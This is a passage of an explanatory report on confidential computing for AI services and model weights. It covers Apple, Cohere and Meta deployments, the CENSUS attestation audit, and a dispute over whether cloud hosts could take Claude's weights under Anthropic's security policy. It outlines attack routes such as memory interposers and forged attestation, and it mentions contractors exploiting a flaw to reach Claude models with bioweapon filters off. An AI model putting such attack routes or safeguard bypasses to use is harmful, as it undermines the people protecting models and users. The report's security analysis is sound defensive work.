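| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | Apple and Google | Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX, Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip |
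| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Customers' prompts and answers | Cohere and the cloud provider | Cloud servers with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp users' messages | Meta | Servers that Meta runs |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (preview) | Google's model weights | The customer that owns the servers | Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs |

### Apple's users on Google's machines

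Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Google's machines handle the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning, with models Apple built using the technology behind Google's Gemini.

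Apple requires that the servers keep no user data after answering and that nobody has special access to them while they run. An attacker also must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.

Apple doesn't rely on TDX and GPU-CC alone to meet these requirements. Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile, so the tenant doesn't need to know what is in it. Apple worries that someone who controls the host could still use side channels, so it requires the firmware and host operating system to be trustworthy too. Apple and Google therefore developed an open-source version of the host software, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Ordinary tenants usually can't read the code that runs beneath their virtual machines.

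Inside the CVM, a separate process handles each request's network data first, so a malicious request has less to attack. The programs that run the model restart often. A second CVM, which takes no input from outside, holds the attested keys.

Two further measures should make stolen signing keys less useful. Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system, and can't remove entries unnoticed. If Apple's devices check this ledger, an attacker's own machine shouldn't pass. For components that could leak user data, attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key stolen from an Intel processor shouldn't be enough to forge it.

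This protects users better against an outsider than against Google. Titan is Google's own chip. Apple doesn't say which two vendors' roots of trust it pairs, but if they are Intel's and Google's, a dishonest Google would already control one, and it has physical access to the Intel processors that hold the other key.

Outsiders should eventually be able to check a lot, because Apple promises to publish all the finished programs, supply research tools and give researchers access to live servers through its bug bounty program. Its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't substitute its own. But when Apple announced this, it was still phasing in the protections over the summer and planned to publish the technical details later in the year.

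### Cohere's and Meta's services

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, launched its encrypted service on September 16, 2026. The customer's software encrypts a prompt with a key that the TEE generated, so the load balancer and the rest of the network carry only ciphertext.

Before sending a prompt, this software checks an attestation result from Intel's verification service. Cohere includes this service among the things a customer has to trust, although Intel offers an optional way to verify the service itself.

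Accounts differ on how much else a customer can inspect. Cohere's documentation describes the programs inside the CVM as open source, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported on launch day that Cohere still planned to open up the full serving software so that auditors could confirm it doesn't log or leak prompts. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner couldn't establish whether the system performs a new check for each request or only when the machine starts, which would be weaker evidence about a machine that has been running for weeks.

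Cohere is fairly frank about the remaining risks. The infrastructure provider can still see the timing and size of traffic, and can stop the service. Cohere also lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as probing the chip or measuring its electromagnetic signals, which are laboratory techniques. The list should also include cheap memory interposers like the one in TEE.fail, which don't require anyone to open a chip.

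Meta's Private Processing differs because Meta runs the service itself and wants to convince users that it can't read their messages. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists it with systems from Apple and Google that are already in production. The post argues that such systems don't give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, since users still have to trust the chip-makers, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Meta's outside security review missed the relay flaw in the service's attested TLS.

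### Who says that their weights are protected?

A system that is good enough for prompts may be too weak for a valuable model, because one compromised server is a much bigger problem for weights than for prompts. Suppose a service spreads its users evenly over 10,000 servers, each holding a copy of the same model, and the owner secretly breaks into one of them. The owner sees about one request in 10,000 and, if Apple's kind of routing works, can't choose whose. But the owner can steal all the weights from that one server.

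Turning on GPU-CC to hide prompts can also hide the model's weights, if the developer encrypts them before delivery and releases the key only after attestation. Neither Apple nor Cohere promises to hide weights. Apple's announcement discusses only users' data, and Cohere's list of what is inside the protected boundary includes prompts and responses but not weights.

The clearest public example of GPU-CC protecting a frontier developer's weights is Google's Gemini. NVIDIA reports that Gemini 3.0 is available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, which lets customers run Google's software on their own premises. Here Google is hiding its weights from the machine's owner, a customer such as a bank.

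SpaceX, which rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, is making the same kind of arrangement to protect its own models on machines it doesn't own. At a Dell conference, the companies said that SpaceX's AI business will bring its latest models to customers' Dell servers, with GPU-CC protecting the weights. NVIDIA's product page now describes this in the present tense but doesn't name a customer. Deepgram, a smaller company that makes speech models, also uses GPU-CC to protect its weights on customers' premises.

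These cases differ from that of a developer renting from a competitor. A bank with the servers on its own premises could in principle attach an interposer or send a GPU to a laboratory. But it probably doesn't want to build a rival to Gemini, and Google can sue it. Google is mostly guarding against a dishonest employee at the bank or a hacker who gets into the bank's network.

NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal product is aimed more directly at frontier developers that rent hardware. Sina names only one developer in connection with it, Cohere, which plans to add it to Model Vault.

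Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have said publicly whether any of their weights run under GPU-CC. Anthropic helped write a detailed design for doing so, but that doesn't show it has deployed one. Claude does run on GB300 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to NVIDIA's *Claude Meets Blackwell Ultra*. These chips combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. Sina reported in October 2026 that NVIDIA was extending confidential computing to the NVL72 racks that contain Grace Blackwell chips, so the presence of such a chip doesn't show that anyone has turned the protection on. The post on private AI clouds offers only a guess that Anthropic and OpenAI are both building something similar to Apple's system.

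Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often keep their security arrangements private. They also have less reason to publish anything about protecting weights than about protecting prompts. A service that hides prompts has to give its users attestation evidence to convince them. When a developer protects its own weights, only its own key service needs that evidence, so the developer could be using GPU-CC on every server without outsiders being able to tell.

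### TPUs and Trainium

Even a developer that uses GPU-CC on every NVIDIA chip may have copies of the same weights elsewhere. Anthropic also runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post surveying which AI chips support confidential computing, elsiejang1 writes that TPUs don't yet. One blog post is modest evidence, and Google could add the feature at any time.

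Trainium's position is less clear. Amazon designs and operates Nitro, the system that separates tenants from each other and from Amazon's staff. A tenant would need to know whether Trainium can produce a signed report about its own firmware and settings, as an H100 does, and who holds the signing key.

When a tenant rents an H100 from Google, the GPU's attestation report traces back to NVIDIA, which doesn't own the data center. A TPU's report would presumably trace back to Google. That could still help a lot against a rogue Google employee, who probably can't get at the signing keys. But a tenant worried about Google itself would be relying on Google's own assurance. TPU attestation would be more useful to a tenant whose TPUs were in another company's data center.

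As elsiejang1 points out, a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data center the developer uses. If a developer keeps the same model on protected GPUs and unprotected TPUs, a thief will target the TPUs. The developer could keep its most valuable models off the less secure chips, but it would then have fewer machines to run them on.

### Renting a confidential GPU

A tenant that wants to build its own protected service can rent the hardware from several clouds. Google made confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell available in preview in all its regions in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). Google also released open-source tools that, like Cohere's client software, let an app encrypt prompts so that only the attested server can decrypt them.

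In October, Google extended support for NVIDIA's confidential computing to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks. Sina lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as other clouds that support the technology.

A tenant can still depend on the cloud provider even when the provider offers all the chips that confidential computing needs. Biderman, Narayan and Ré of Stanford found this when they built a private chat system on Azure's confidential H100s, described in *Mind the Trust Gap*. They set out to trust NVIDIA and AMD but not the cloud provider or anyone who ran the data center. In their design, the user's computer would check reports from the CPU and GPU before sending a prompt, and compare the virtual machine's hash with a published value.

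The Azure machines available to Biderman and colleagues ran closed-source virtual machine code and a full operating system, so the team warns that its demonstration "actually requires trust in Azure". The hash could show that the code hadn't changed, but not what the code did. To avoid trusting Azure, a tenant would need code it could inspect or its own virtualization system.

Attestation also added 2 to 6 seconds to the start of each chat, partly because it had to contact services at Azure and NVIDIA. The delay is tolerable, but the tenant relied on Azure for part of the check. The system was a research prototype, and a customer with more time or a different contract might do better.

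### The CENSUS audit

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, is the most detailed public check of a rented confidential GPU. Google gave CENSUS early access to machines with an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. CENSUS wanted to know whether a tenant could verify everything from the CPU to the GPU, and shared the first version of the paper with Google and Intel for comment.

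To test the CPU's report, the team packed the kernel (the core of the operating system), startup files and startup options from a standard Ubuntu disk image into a single file. They calculated the hashes that a CVM started from this file should produce, then started one on Google's cloud and compared the signed report with their predictions. They also tried to rebuild some of Intel's software from source code to see if they got the same hashes.

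| Component | Supplier | What CENSUS could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and startup files | Tenant | The reported hash matched the prediction exactly |
| The CVM's boot firmware | Google | The hash matched the one from Google's tool, but the source code was closed |
| TDX module, which isolates CVMs | Intel | Only the reported hash, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it |
| Enclave that signs TDX reports | Intel | A copy built from the published source had the same hash |
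| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's service accepted the measurements |

The tenant could therefore verify its own software well, but it could usually confirm only that the firmware underneath was the version the supplier intended. Google's boot firmware matters most in a dispute between a tenant and Google, because it runs inside the CVM before any of the tenant's own code. CENSUS says a tenant must either accept this firmware blindly or do a lot of reverse engineering.

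The team also had to connect the two reports itself, because Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU didn't work on Google's cloud at the time. Its solution had five steps:

1. The tenant's computer sends a random number to the CVM.
2. The CVM creates a new key and a certificate for it. It puts the random number and a hash of the certificate into its CPU report.
3. The tenant's computer checks the report and then connects to the CVM, accepting only that certificate.
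4. A program inside the CVM confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in developer mode. It then has the GPU attested and returns the signed result.
5. The tenant's computer checks this result against its policy and uploads the workload over the same connection.

This ties the GPU's result to a particular CVM, because the tenant has already verified the software that collects it. An owner who can forge the CPU's report could also fake the GPU's result, as TEE.fail showed six months later.

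The audit also found a few smaller problems. One was a bug in Intel's verification service, which CENSUS reported. The bug was an accident, but CENSUS still recommends that tenants compare the service's signed answer with the original report rather than trust the service alone. Intel can also derive the key that certifies each processor's reports, so it could sign an altered report without breaking the chain of certificates, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

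The deployment guide specified version 550 of NVIDIA's driver, and installing version 565 instead crashed the virtual machine. This could be a problem for a tenant that needs a newer driver to fix a security hole.

CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. But it checked whether the evidence was consistent and complete, and didn't try to break into the CVM or attach anything to the server. Its results date from April 2025, and Intel now documents a combined CPU and GPU check, so that gap may have closed. Gu and colleagues tested the GPU in more depth, but on a server they controlled, so their tests provide little evidence about the components that a cloud company adds.

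### A false alarm on Google Cloud

A GPU can fail attestation even when there is no attacker. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that the check may fail because the measurement at index 9 doesn't match its expected value. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. In the meantime, Google tells customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, since rebooting from inside it doesn't help.

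Tampering with the GPU would also produce a mismatched measurement, so the safe policy is to withhold the key whenever the check fails, even if Google's known fault is the likely cause. The tenant then loses some time to restarts, but an attacker does not get the key. Engineers who see the same false alarm every week may, however, set the verifier to ignore that measurement. The verifier would then miss any tampering that shows up only there.

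The documentation also shows that some of the evidence can come from Google itself, which runs the virtual TPM that records what each CVM loads at startup. On AMD machines, the report signed by the processor covers the hardware and firmware, but the record of the boot loader and kernel comes from the virtual TPM. On Intel machines, the TDX report can also cover the later stages of startup, with every measurement rooted in the hardware. A tenant that doesn't want to rely on Google for this evidence is better off using Intel, or building an AMD image whose first measured component checks everything after it.

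The same problem affects disk encryption. CENSUS describes two ways to store the key to a CVM's disk. An outside key service can release the key after attestation, which lets the tenant cut off access later but stops the machine from starting if the service is unreachable. Or the virtual TPM can lock the key so that only the same CVM, in the same state, can recover it. CENSUS treats this mainly as a choice between control and convenience. For a tenant that distrusts Google, the second option's bigger drawback is that it entrusts the key to software that Google runs.

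Tenants can do the GPU part of the check more independently. Google publishes the source code of a tool that collects the GPU's evidence and verifies it in separate steps. The tenant can choose the nonce on its own computer, have the CVM collect the evidence, and then verify the file on its own computer. Google recommends Secure Boot, which allows only signed versions of the driver to load. This would stop a crudely altered driver like the one that passed NVIDIA's attestation in the forum test, but the tenant should still confirm through the CPU's report that Secure Boot is on.

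### Adoption and the hostile owner

The technology is practical enough that Apple offers it to users worldwide and Cohere provides it at no extra charge. There also seems to be demand for it. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after the company changed its data retention policy. Customers like these might pay for a service whose operator can't see their prompts.

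Adoption is much weaker evidence that the protection would hold against an owner who attacked it. Google has strong commercial reasons not to attack Apple's servers, so years without a known theft would mostly suggest that Google hadn't tried. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, because copying weights and prompts leaves the originals in place. Apple's bug bounty will at least let independent researchers attack the software on live machines. A developer worried about the machines' owner would learn more if Google gave some of those researchers physical access to a server and let them attack it with an interposer, but neither company's announcement mentions such a test.

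## The dispute over whether cloud companies could take Claude's weights

In late 2025, when Microsoft announced that its cloud would offer Claude, a critic of Anthropic argued in public that the company was probably breaking its own security commitments. Claude was already running in Amazon's and Google's data centers, and all three cloud companies develop AI models of their own. The critic thought that any of them could take Claude's weights if a senior executive ordered it. The argument has four premises:

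1. **The weights are there.** Customers can use Claude in many of the regions these companies serve, so the weights must be on ordinary servers in many of their data centers.
2. **An executive could order physical access.** The cloud company controls the cameras and the entry logs. Its staff could alter a log, or quietly send a new copy of Claude to a machine they had prepared.
3. **A skilled team could then extract the weights.** The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and people with unlimited access to the hardware have many ways to read its memory.
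4. **Anthropic had promised to stop such attackers.** Its policy listed corporate espionage teams among the thieves it would protect against, with no exception for teams at cloud companies.

The critic didn't call this arrangement reckless. The complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing.

The dispute was about whether a cloud company could steal Claude's weights, whether it would try, and what exactly Anthropic had promised. Nobody seriously disputed that the weights are on cloud companies' machines. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure among the services that offered its best models at the time. Versions of Claude for national security work run in Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds.

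### Could a cloud company do it?

The best technical reply to the critic was about Nitro, the system of custom cards, security chips and a stripped-down hypervisor that Amazon uses in its servers. An administrator can log in to most servers and look around, but Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, explains that Nitro has no staff login and no "root" account with full control. Amazon's operators can maintain a server only by sending it commands from a short approved list, and none of those commands can access customer data. One defender of Anthropic argued that any competently run cloud has similar controls, so an executive who walked up to a server still couldn't access its data.

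Amazon hired the security company NCC Group to review these claims. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven, including the claims that no employee can log in to a host, the system logs every use of the maintenance commands, and hosts run only signed software. They concluded that Nitro's design supports all seven. They also found that operators' credentials expire quickly and that quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect.

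This is good evidence that a rogue administrator at Amazon would struggle to steal weights remotely. But the critic was worried about people with physical access. Redford and Kuan's review for NCC Group didn't cover the physical security of the data centers, and it either excluded physical attacks or left them to another study. They didn't assess the Nitro cards, the hypervisor or the firmware either. They mostly interviewed Nitro's engineers and read Amazon's documents. They ran no tests, and they say they can't confirm that the real system matches its design.

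Liguori's statement that no person can read the memory of a customer's virtual machine is therefore broader than the claims NCC Group reviewed. An attacker with an interposer doesn't need to log in or send an approved command.

The review also doesn't cover later policy changes that Amazon might choose or be forced to make, such as an executive's order to steal a customer's weights. Redford and Kuan believe that neither an operator nor a Nitro developer could slip unauthorized code into the system, but in the critic's scenario Amazon's management authorizes the code. Nitro would still help, because a software change has to go through several people, and any of them might refuse or disclose the plan.

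Redford and Kuan also note that Amazon chose a design in which a malicious insider could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. That is a sensible goal for most customers, but it is much less reassuring for an AI developer whose whole model may be on one server.

Another outsider assumed that Claude's weights were already kept inside a trusted execution environment, but Anthropic hasn't said so. Its February report describes ten notable security controls, including approval by a second employee before anyone can access the weights, hardware keys for logging in, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Confidential computing isn't on the list, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use it, since Anthropic redacted parts of the report and didn't claim that the list was complete.

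The listed controls target hackers and Anthropic's own staff. If the limit on outgoing data were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need more than two days to send out a two-terabyte model, which would give Anthropic time to notice. But a cloud company that read the weights directly from the hardware could carry them out of the building on a drive. If the company already had the encrypted file on its disks, it would need only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

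The critic is probably right that an owner with full custody of the machines could take the weights. Anthropic's own white paper with Pattern Labs recommends protections that data centers didn't normally have, and the memory-bus attacks of 2025 showed that even servers with confidential computing can leak their keys. It is less clear whether the theft would be as easy as the critic suggested. That would depend on the chip and on how the cloud company had set up the server, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a theft on a frontier model. The NCC Group review covers only Amazon, so it can't settle the question for Google or Microsoft.

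### Would anyone try?

The critic guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think it worth trying against a competitor within the next year. Both figures were rough personal guesses, not based on data.

Many people thought even 6 percent was absurdly high. One of them thought there was almost no chance that Microsoft has a team for attacking its own American customers. An Anthropic employee also doubted that such teams exist and thought executives were unlikely to approve a theft unless AI became far more capable.

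US law gives cloud executives strong reasons not to steal a developer's weights. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and a court can fine a company up to three times the value of what it stole. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets the victim sue in federal court. If the theft was deliberate, the court can add up to twice the victim's losses to ordinary damages. In extreme cases it can order property seized without warning the accused. The victim must show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, so encryption and attestation could help a developer in court even if they failed to prevent the theft.

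A cloud company that stole weights would presumably break its contract with the developer, and its other customers would have reason to leave. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, so they would be damaging a company they partly own.

The critic answered that companies sometimes commit serious crimes anyway, and gave the example of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years with less to gain. The critic also sketched a case in which theft might make business sense. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's value depended on having the best model, stolen weights raised its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was 10 percent. The expected gain, as a share of the company's value, would be:

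*0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03*

If getting caught would cost the company a fraction *L* of its value, the theft pays only when:

*0.10 × L < 0.03, so L < 0.30*

With these numbers, the theft is worthwhile only if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days of the emissions scandal. A loss that size would make the theft slightly unprofitable on average, even before counting the executives' risk of prison. But if the chance of getting caught were only 5 percent, the theft would be worthwhile unless discovery cost the company 60 percent of its value.

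The Volkswagen example is more persuasive as evidence that companies don't always make this calculation. An executive who expects to be fired for falling behind a rival may care more about keeping the job than about the share price. The critic's scenario requires only one such executive, but also a team willing to follow the order and keep quiet.

SpaceX has more at stake than Microsoft. It could lose most of its income if Anthropic and Google caught it stealing, but it might also gain more from the theft, because it is trying to catch up with Anthropic's models.

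The deterrents all depend on someone discovering the copying. A company that copied Claude's weights could study them privately and use what it learned in its own models, which would leave Anthropic with little evidence for a lawsuit.

So far, the actual problems have been more ordinary. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get access to Claude models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights. The case involved curious or dishonest people at a business partner, who are a much more common problem than executives ordering a theft.

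### What had Anthropic promised?

The promise was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers listed in the policy included corporate espionage teams, criminal hackers and Anthropic's own employees.

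The standard also had exceptions, including one for "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This exception took effect on May 14, 2025, and Anthropic describes it as a minor revision to a footnote. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put the ASL-3 standard into effect the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4.

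The argument turned on whether someone who works for Amazon can be an Anthropic "insider":

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Is a cloud executive with no permission to use the weights excluded? | Must Anthropic be able to stop that executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff | No | Yes |
| Anyone with access to the machines | Yes | No |
| Anyone with permission to access the weights | No | Yes |

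The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff, and was about 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree. Anthropic's replies were harder to reconcile. A security executive said the company applied its ASL-3 protections in its partners' data centers without exception, but couldn't discuss particular partners. Another senior employee first said the May 2025 change put the critic's scenario outside the policy, but later explained that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with permission to access the weights. By that definition, the promise covered cloud workers who could touch the machines but had no such permission, and the employee's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

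That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the promise harder to keep. If Amazon's executives don't have permission to access the weights, Anthropic has to be able to stop them, and the technical evidence suggests it probably couldn't.

The policy's wording doesn't fully support any side. The definition refers to access to the systems, so read literally it could include a data center technician. But Anthropic explained the change by arguing that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model, which sounds like a description of its own staff. The critic estimated that including the cloud companies' people would raise the number of excluded insiders from perhaps 50 or 100 to 2,000 or 3,000, although the Anthropic employee disputed that so many had authorized access.

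Another exception could apply to the cloud companies. The policy excluded about ten non-state organizations with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Google could easily be one of them, since it employs a well-known team to find such flaws. The critic argued that a company doesn't need such an attack to steal weights from its own data center, but the exception depends on what an organization is capable of. The promise was too vague for anyone to show clearly that Anthropic broke it, and a reader could easily have thought it covered more than Anthropic intended.

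Anthropic's reasons for the exception make more sense than the wording of the exception. The policy is about catastrophes, such as a terrorist group using Claude to build a biological weapon. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. A rival company that took Claude's weights to improve its own products would greatly harm Anthropic's business but wouldn't necessarily make such an attack more likely.

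### RAND's levels and the current policy

The research organization RAND published a scale of five security levels in 2024, which AI companies often use to describe how well they protect their weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
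| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND treats unauthorized physical access as one of several routes to the weights and expects stronger defenses against it at each successive security level. For SL3, it imagines an attack by about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million, and possibly existing access to the organization. A dishonest technician at a cloud company fits this level fairly well, but the company as a whole would combine an insider's access with far more money and staff. A developer that wanted protection from the cloud company itself would probably need to aim for SL4 or higher.

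The Anthropic employee in the dispute promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the accompanying risk report kept almost the same definition of a sophisticated insider and still listed corporate espionage among the threats it covers. Anthropic had said in 2025 that its models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders, but in the new report it admitted that stopping them would take more security than it had achieved.

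Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, contains no rule about the staff of cloud companies. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security and controls on insiders, including a company's own chief executive, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It also suggests that companies under a credible shared safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, Anthropic could host Claude with Google without defending the weights against Google. That might be acceptable for preventing catastrophes, but Anthropic would still need to protect its trade secrets.

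In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the machines themselves, which it aims to mostly achieve by July 2027. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centers and rents more servers without a cloud company's software on them. Copies of Claude in Anthropic's own data centers would not need protection from an outside landlord. Anthropic has also built prototypes of highly isolated computing environments, but it focused on how much they would slow down its work and did less on physical security.

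Other developers don't seem to have addressed the question more clearly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the developers it studied all commit to protecting their weights from increasingly sophisticated attackers as their models become more dangerous. Such commitments classify attackers by skill, but don't specify what a developer should do about a skilled company that it pays to host the weights.

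## Why the owner can still stop the workload

A data center owner can shut down a model without trying to steal it. NVIDIA acknowledges in its threat model that confidential computing doesn't protect against denial of service, and that the operator "can still power the box off", block the network or refuse to launch a virtual machine. Under NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, customers must still trust the operator to keep the machines running, though not with unencrypted weights or keys.

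### Why encryption can't help

Encryption makes data useless to anyone without the key, but the owner can stop a model without using its data or knowing which model it is. The model needs electricity, cooling, processor time and a network connection. The owner supplies all four, and nothing that happens inside the chip can replace them.

The owner could also just slow the model until users give up, because the hypervisor decides how much processor time a CVM gets. The tenant would notice but might not be able to tell sabotage from a fault. Attestation wouldn't settle the question, because it shows which software is running but not why it is slow, and a machine without power can't send a report.

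The only real defense is to rent from more than one owner and keep some capacity spare. Suppose a tenant needs *D* GPUs to serve its users, and one owner supplies a fraction *f* of all the GPUs it rents. To keep serving everyone after losing that owner, the tenant needs a total of:

*C = D / (1 − f)*

If the owner supplies 30 percent of the tenant's GPUs, the tenant has to rent 43 percent more GPUs than it normally needs to keep full capacity after a cut-off. Well-tuned encryption adds only a few percent of overhead, so protection against a cut-off is much more expensive than protection against snooping. Developers usually have better uses for idle GPUs. In an emergency, they would probably pause research and training and use the remaining GPUs to serve paying customers.

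### What happens when the power goes off

The owner can destroy a running copy of a model without learning anything from it. If the owner cuts the power to a server where a developer's model is running in a CVM with eight GPUs, the plaintext weights soon fade from the GPUs' memory, and the GPUs wipe whatever is left when they restart. The keys for the CPU's memory and for the link to the GPUs disappear too.

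Users whose requests were in progress have to send them again. A training run loses its work since the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the partly trained model. If a run on 10,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour, a power cut just before the next save wastes almost 10,000 GPU-hours.

The encrypted weights are still on the owner's disks, where the owner can delete them but can't read them. The owner can also start the developer's image again, but the new CVM has to request the key from the key service, and the developer can refuse. On an ordinary server, an owner who ended the lease could use the weights to run the model itself, but GPU-CC prevents that.

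Blocking the network works more slowly. The model stays in memory, but nobody can reach it. If the CVM has to keep renewing its permission, as under OPAQUE's manifest, a long enough block also shuts the model down. The CVM then has to pass attestation again after the owner restores the connection.

### Starting again somewhere else

To restart the model in another company's data center, the developer needs a copy of the weights, the key, and enough free GPUs.

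Copying the model is easy. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, and a careful developer will already have put a copy at the destination.

Some of the arrangements that best protect the encryption key from thieves also make it easier to lose. If the key service runs only in TEEs in one owner's building and has no permanent storage, the owner could destroy every copy of the key by turning off the power. Similarly, if a virtual TPM locks a disk key to one CVM, a machine elsewhere can't recover it. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping a second key service or a backup key under its own control.

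The replacement machines also have to pass attestation. Another cloud company may use different boot firmware, which produces a different hash, and a developer that accepts only listed processors has to add the new ones. This is simple to arrange in advance, but during an outage engineers may be tempted to loosen the attestation rules to restore service. A hostile owner could cause an outage for that reason.

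For a large developer, the hardest part of moving the workload is likely to be finding enough GPUs. The weights can be moved in half an hour, but hundreds of thousands of spare GPUs may not exist anywhere.

### A blunter tool

GPU-CC leaves the owner's off switch alone but takes away most of its finer controls.

| What the owner wants to do | Ordinary server | Server with GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow the whole machine | Yes | Yes |
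| Cut off one of the developer's users | Yes | Only if the owner can recognize that user's connection |
| Block requests about one subject | Yes | No |
| Change the model's answers | Yes | Only by breaking the protection |
| Run the model after the lease ends | Yes | Only with the key |

An owner that can read prompts could block questions about its own products or secretly make a rival's model give worse answers. If the owner sees ciphertext instead, it can judge requests only by their size, timing and network address. The address may reveal little, because users often connect to the developer's gateway, which passes their requests to the data center. Since the owner can't pick out the requests it dislikes, it can block them only by stopping the whole machine and perhaps losing the rent.

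That discourages petty interference. It may also be a drawback for anyone who wants data centers to stop dangerous AI in an emergency. The owner can still stop the workload, but can't see the requests that might show when to do so.

A cut-off is also much harder to hide than theft. Customers notice within seconds that a service has stopped, so an owner that cares about its reputation has a stronger reason not to stop it. The owner could still blame a short interruption on maintenance.

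### Stopping key release everywhere

The owner can stop only its own machines. Attestation lets some other companies stop confidential workloads in every data center at once, because a server that can't pass the attestation check can't get its key.

If NVIDIA revokes one GPU's certificate, that GPU fails the check. If it revokes a certificate higher in the chain, all GPUs below that certificate fail, whoever owns them. NVIDIA could get a similar result by revoking its approval of a firmware version. Intel and AMD have the same power over their processors.

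Revocation doesn't stop a running model, because the CVM already has the key. The model stops at the next restart, or at the next check if the developer repeats attestation. A developer that checks every hour would catch a stolen signing key sooner, but a mistaken revocation would also shut down its service within an hour.

The company that runs the verifier can do much the same by removing an image from its approved list. NVIDIA gives the key-release authority control over both the reference values and the verifier's policy, so whoever has that role can stop new servers from starting anywhere. A developer with this control can quickly retire an image that has a security hole. If an outside company has it instead, the developer depends on both that company and the machines' owner to start new servers.

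A shutdown could also happen by accident. Intel's combined check returns nothing when NVIDIA's service is down, and Google Cloud has had a fault that makes genuine GPUs fail attestation. After an attack like TEE.fail, a manufacturer such as Intel could revoke the certificates of every processor that an interposer could compromise, but this would also cut off the honest tenants using those processors. If it waited for proof that someone had stolen a particular key, the thief could use the key in the meantime. A government could perhaps order a revocation too. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies, so a US order might affect data centers in other countries.

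A developer that runs its own verifier can get around this by accepting the chip's signature anyway, because revocation doesn't make the signature mathematically invalid. But the developer would then have to decide for itself whether the manufacturer had revoked the certificate because someone had really stolen the key.

### The Colossus lease

Anthropic leases SpaceX's Colossus data centers, so it depends on SpaceX to keep the machines on. Colossus 1 contains H100, H200 and GB200 chips, and Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If SpaceX cut off the machines, it would therefore affect people using Claude at that moment.

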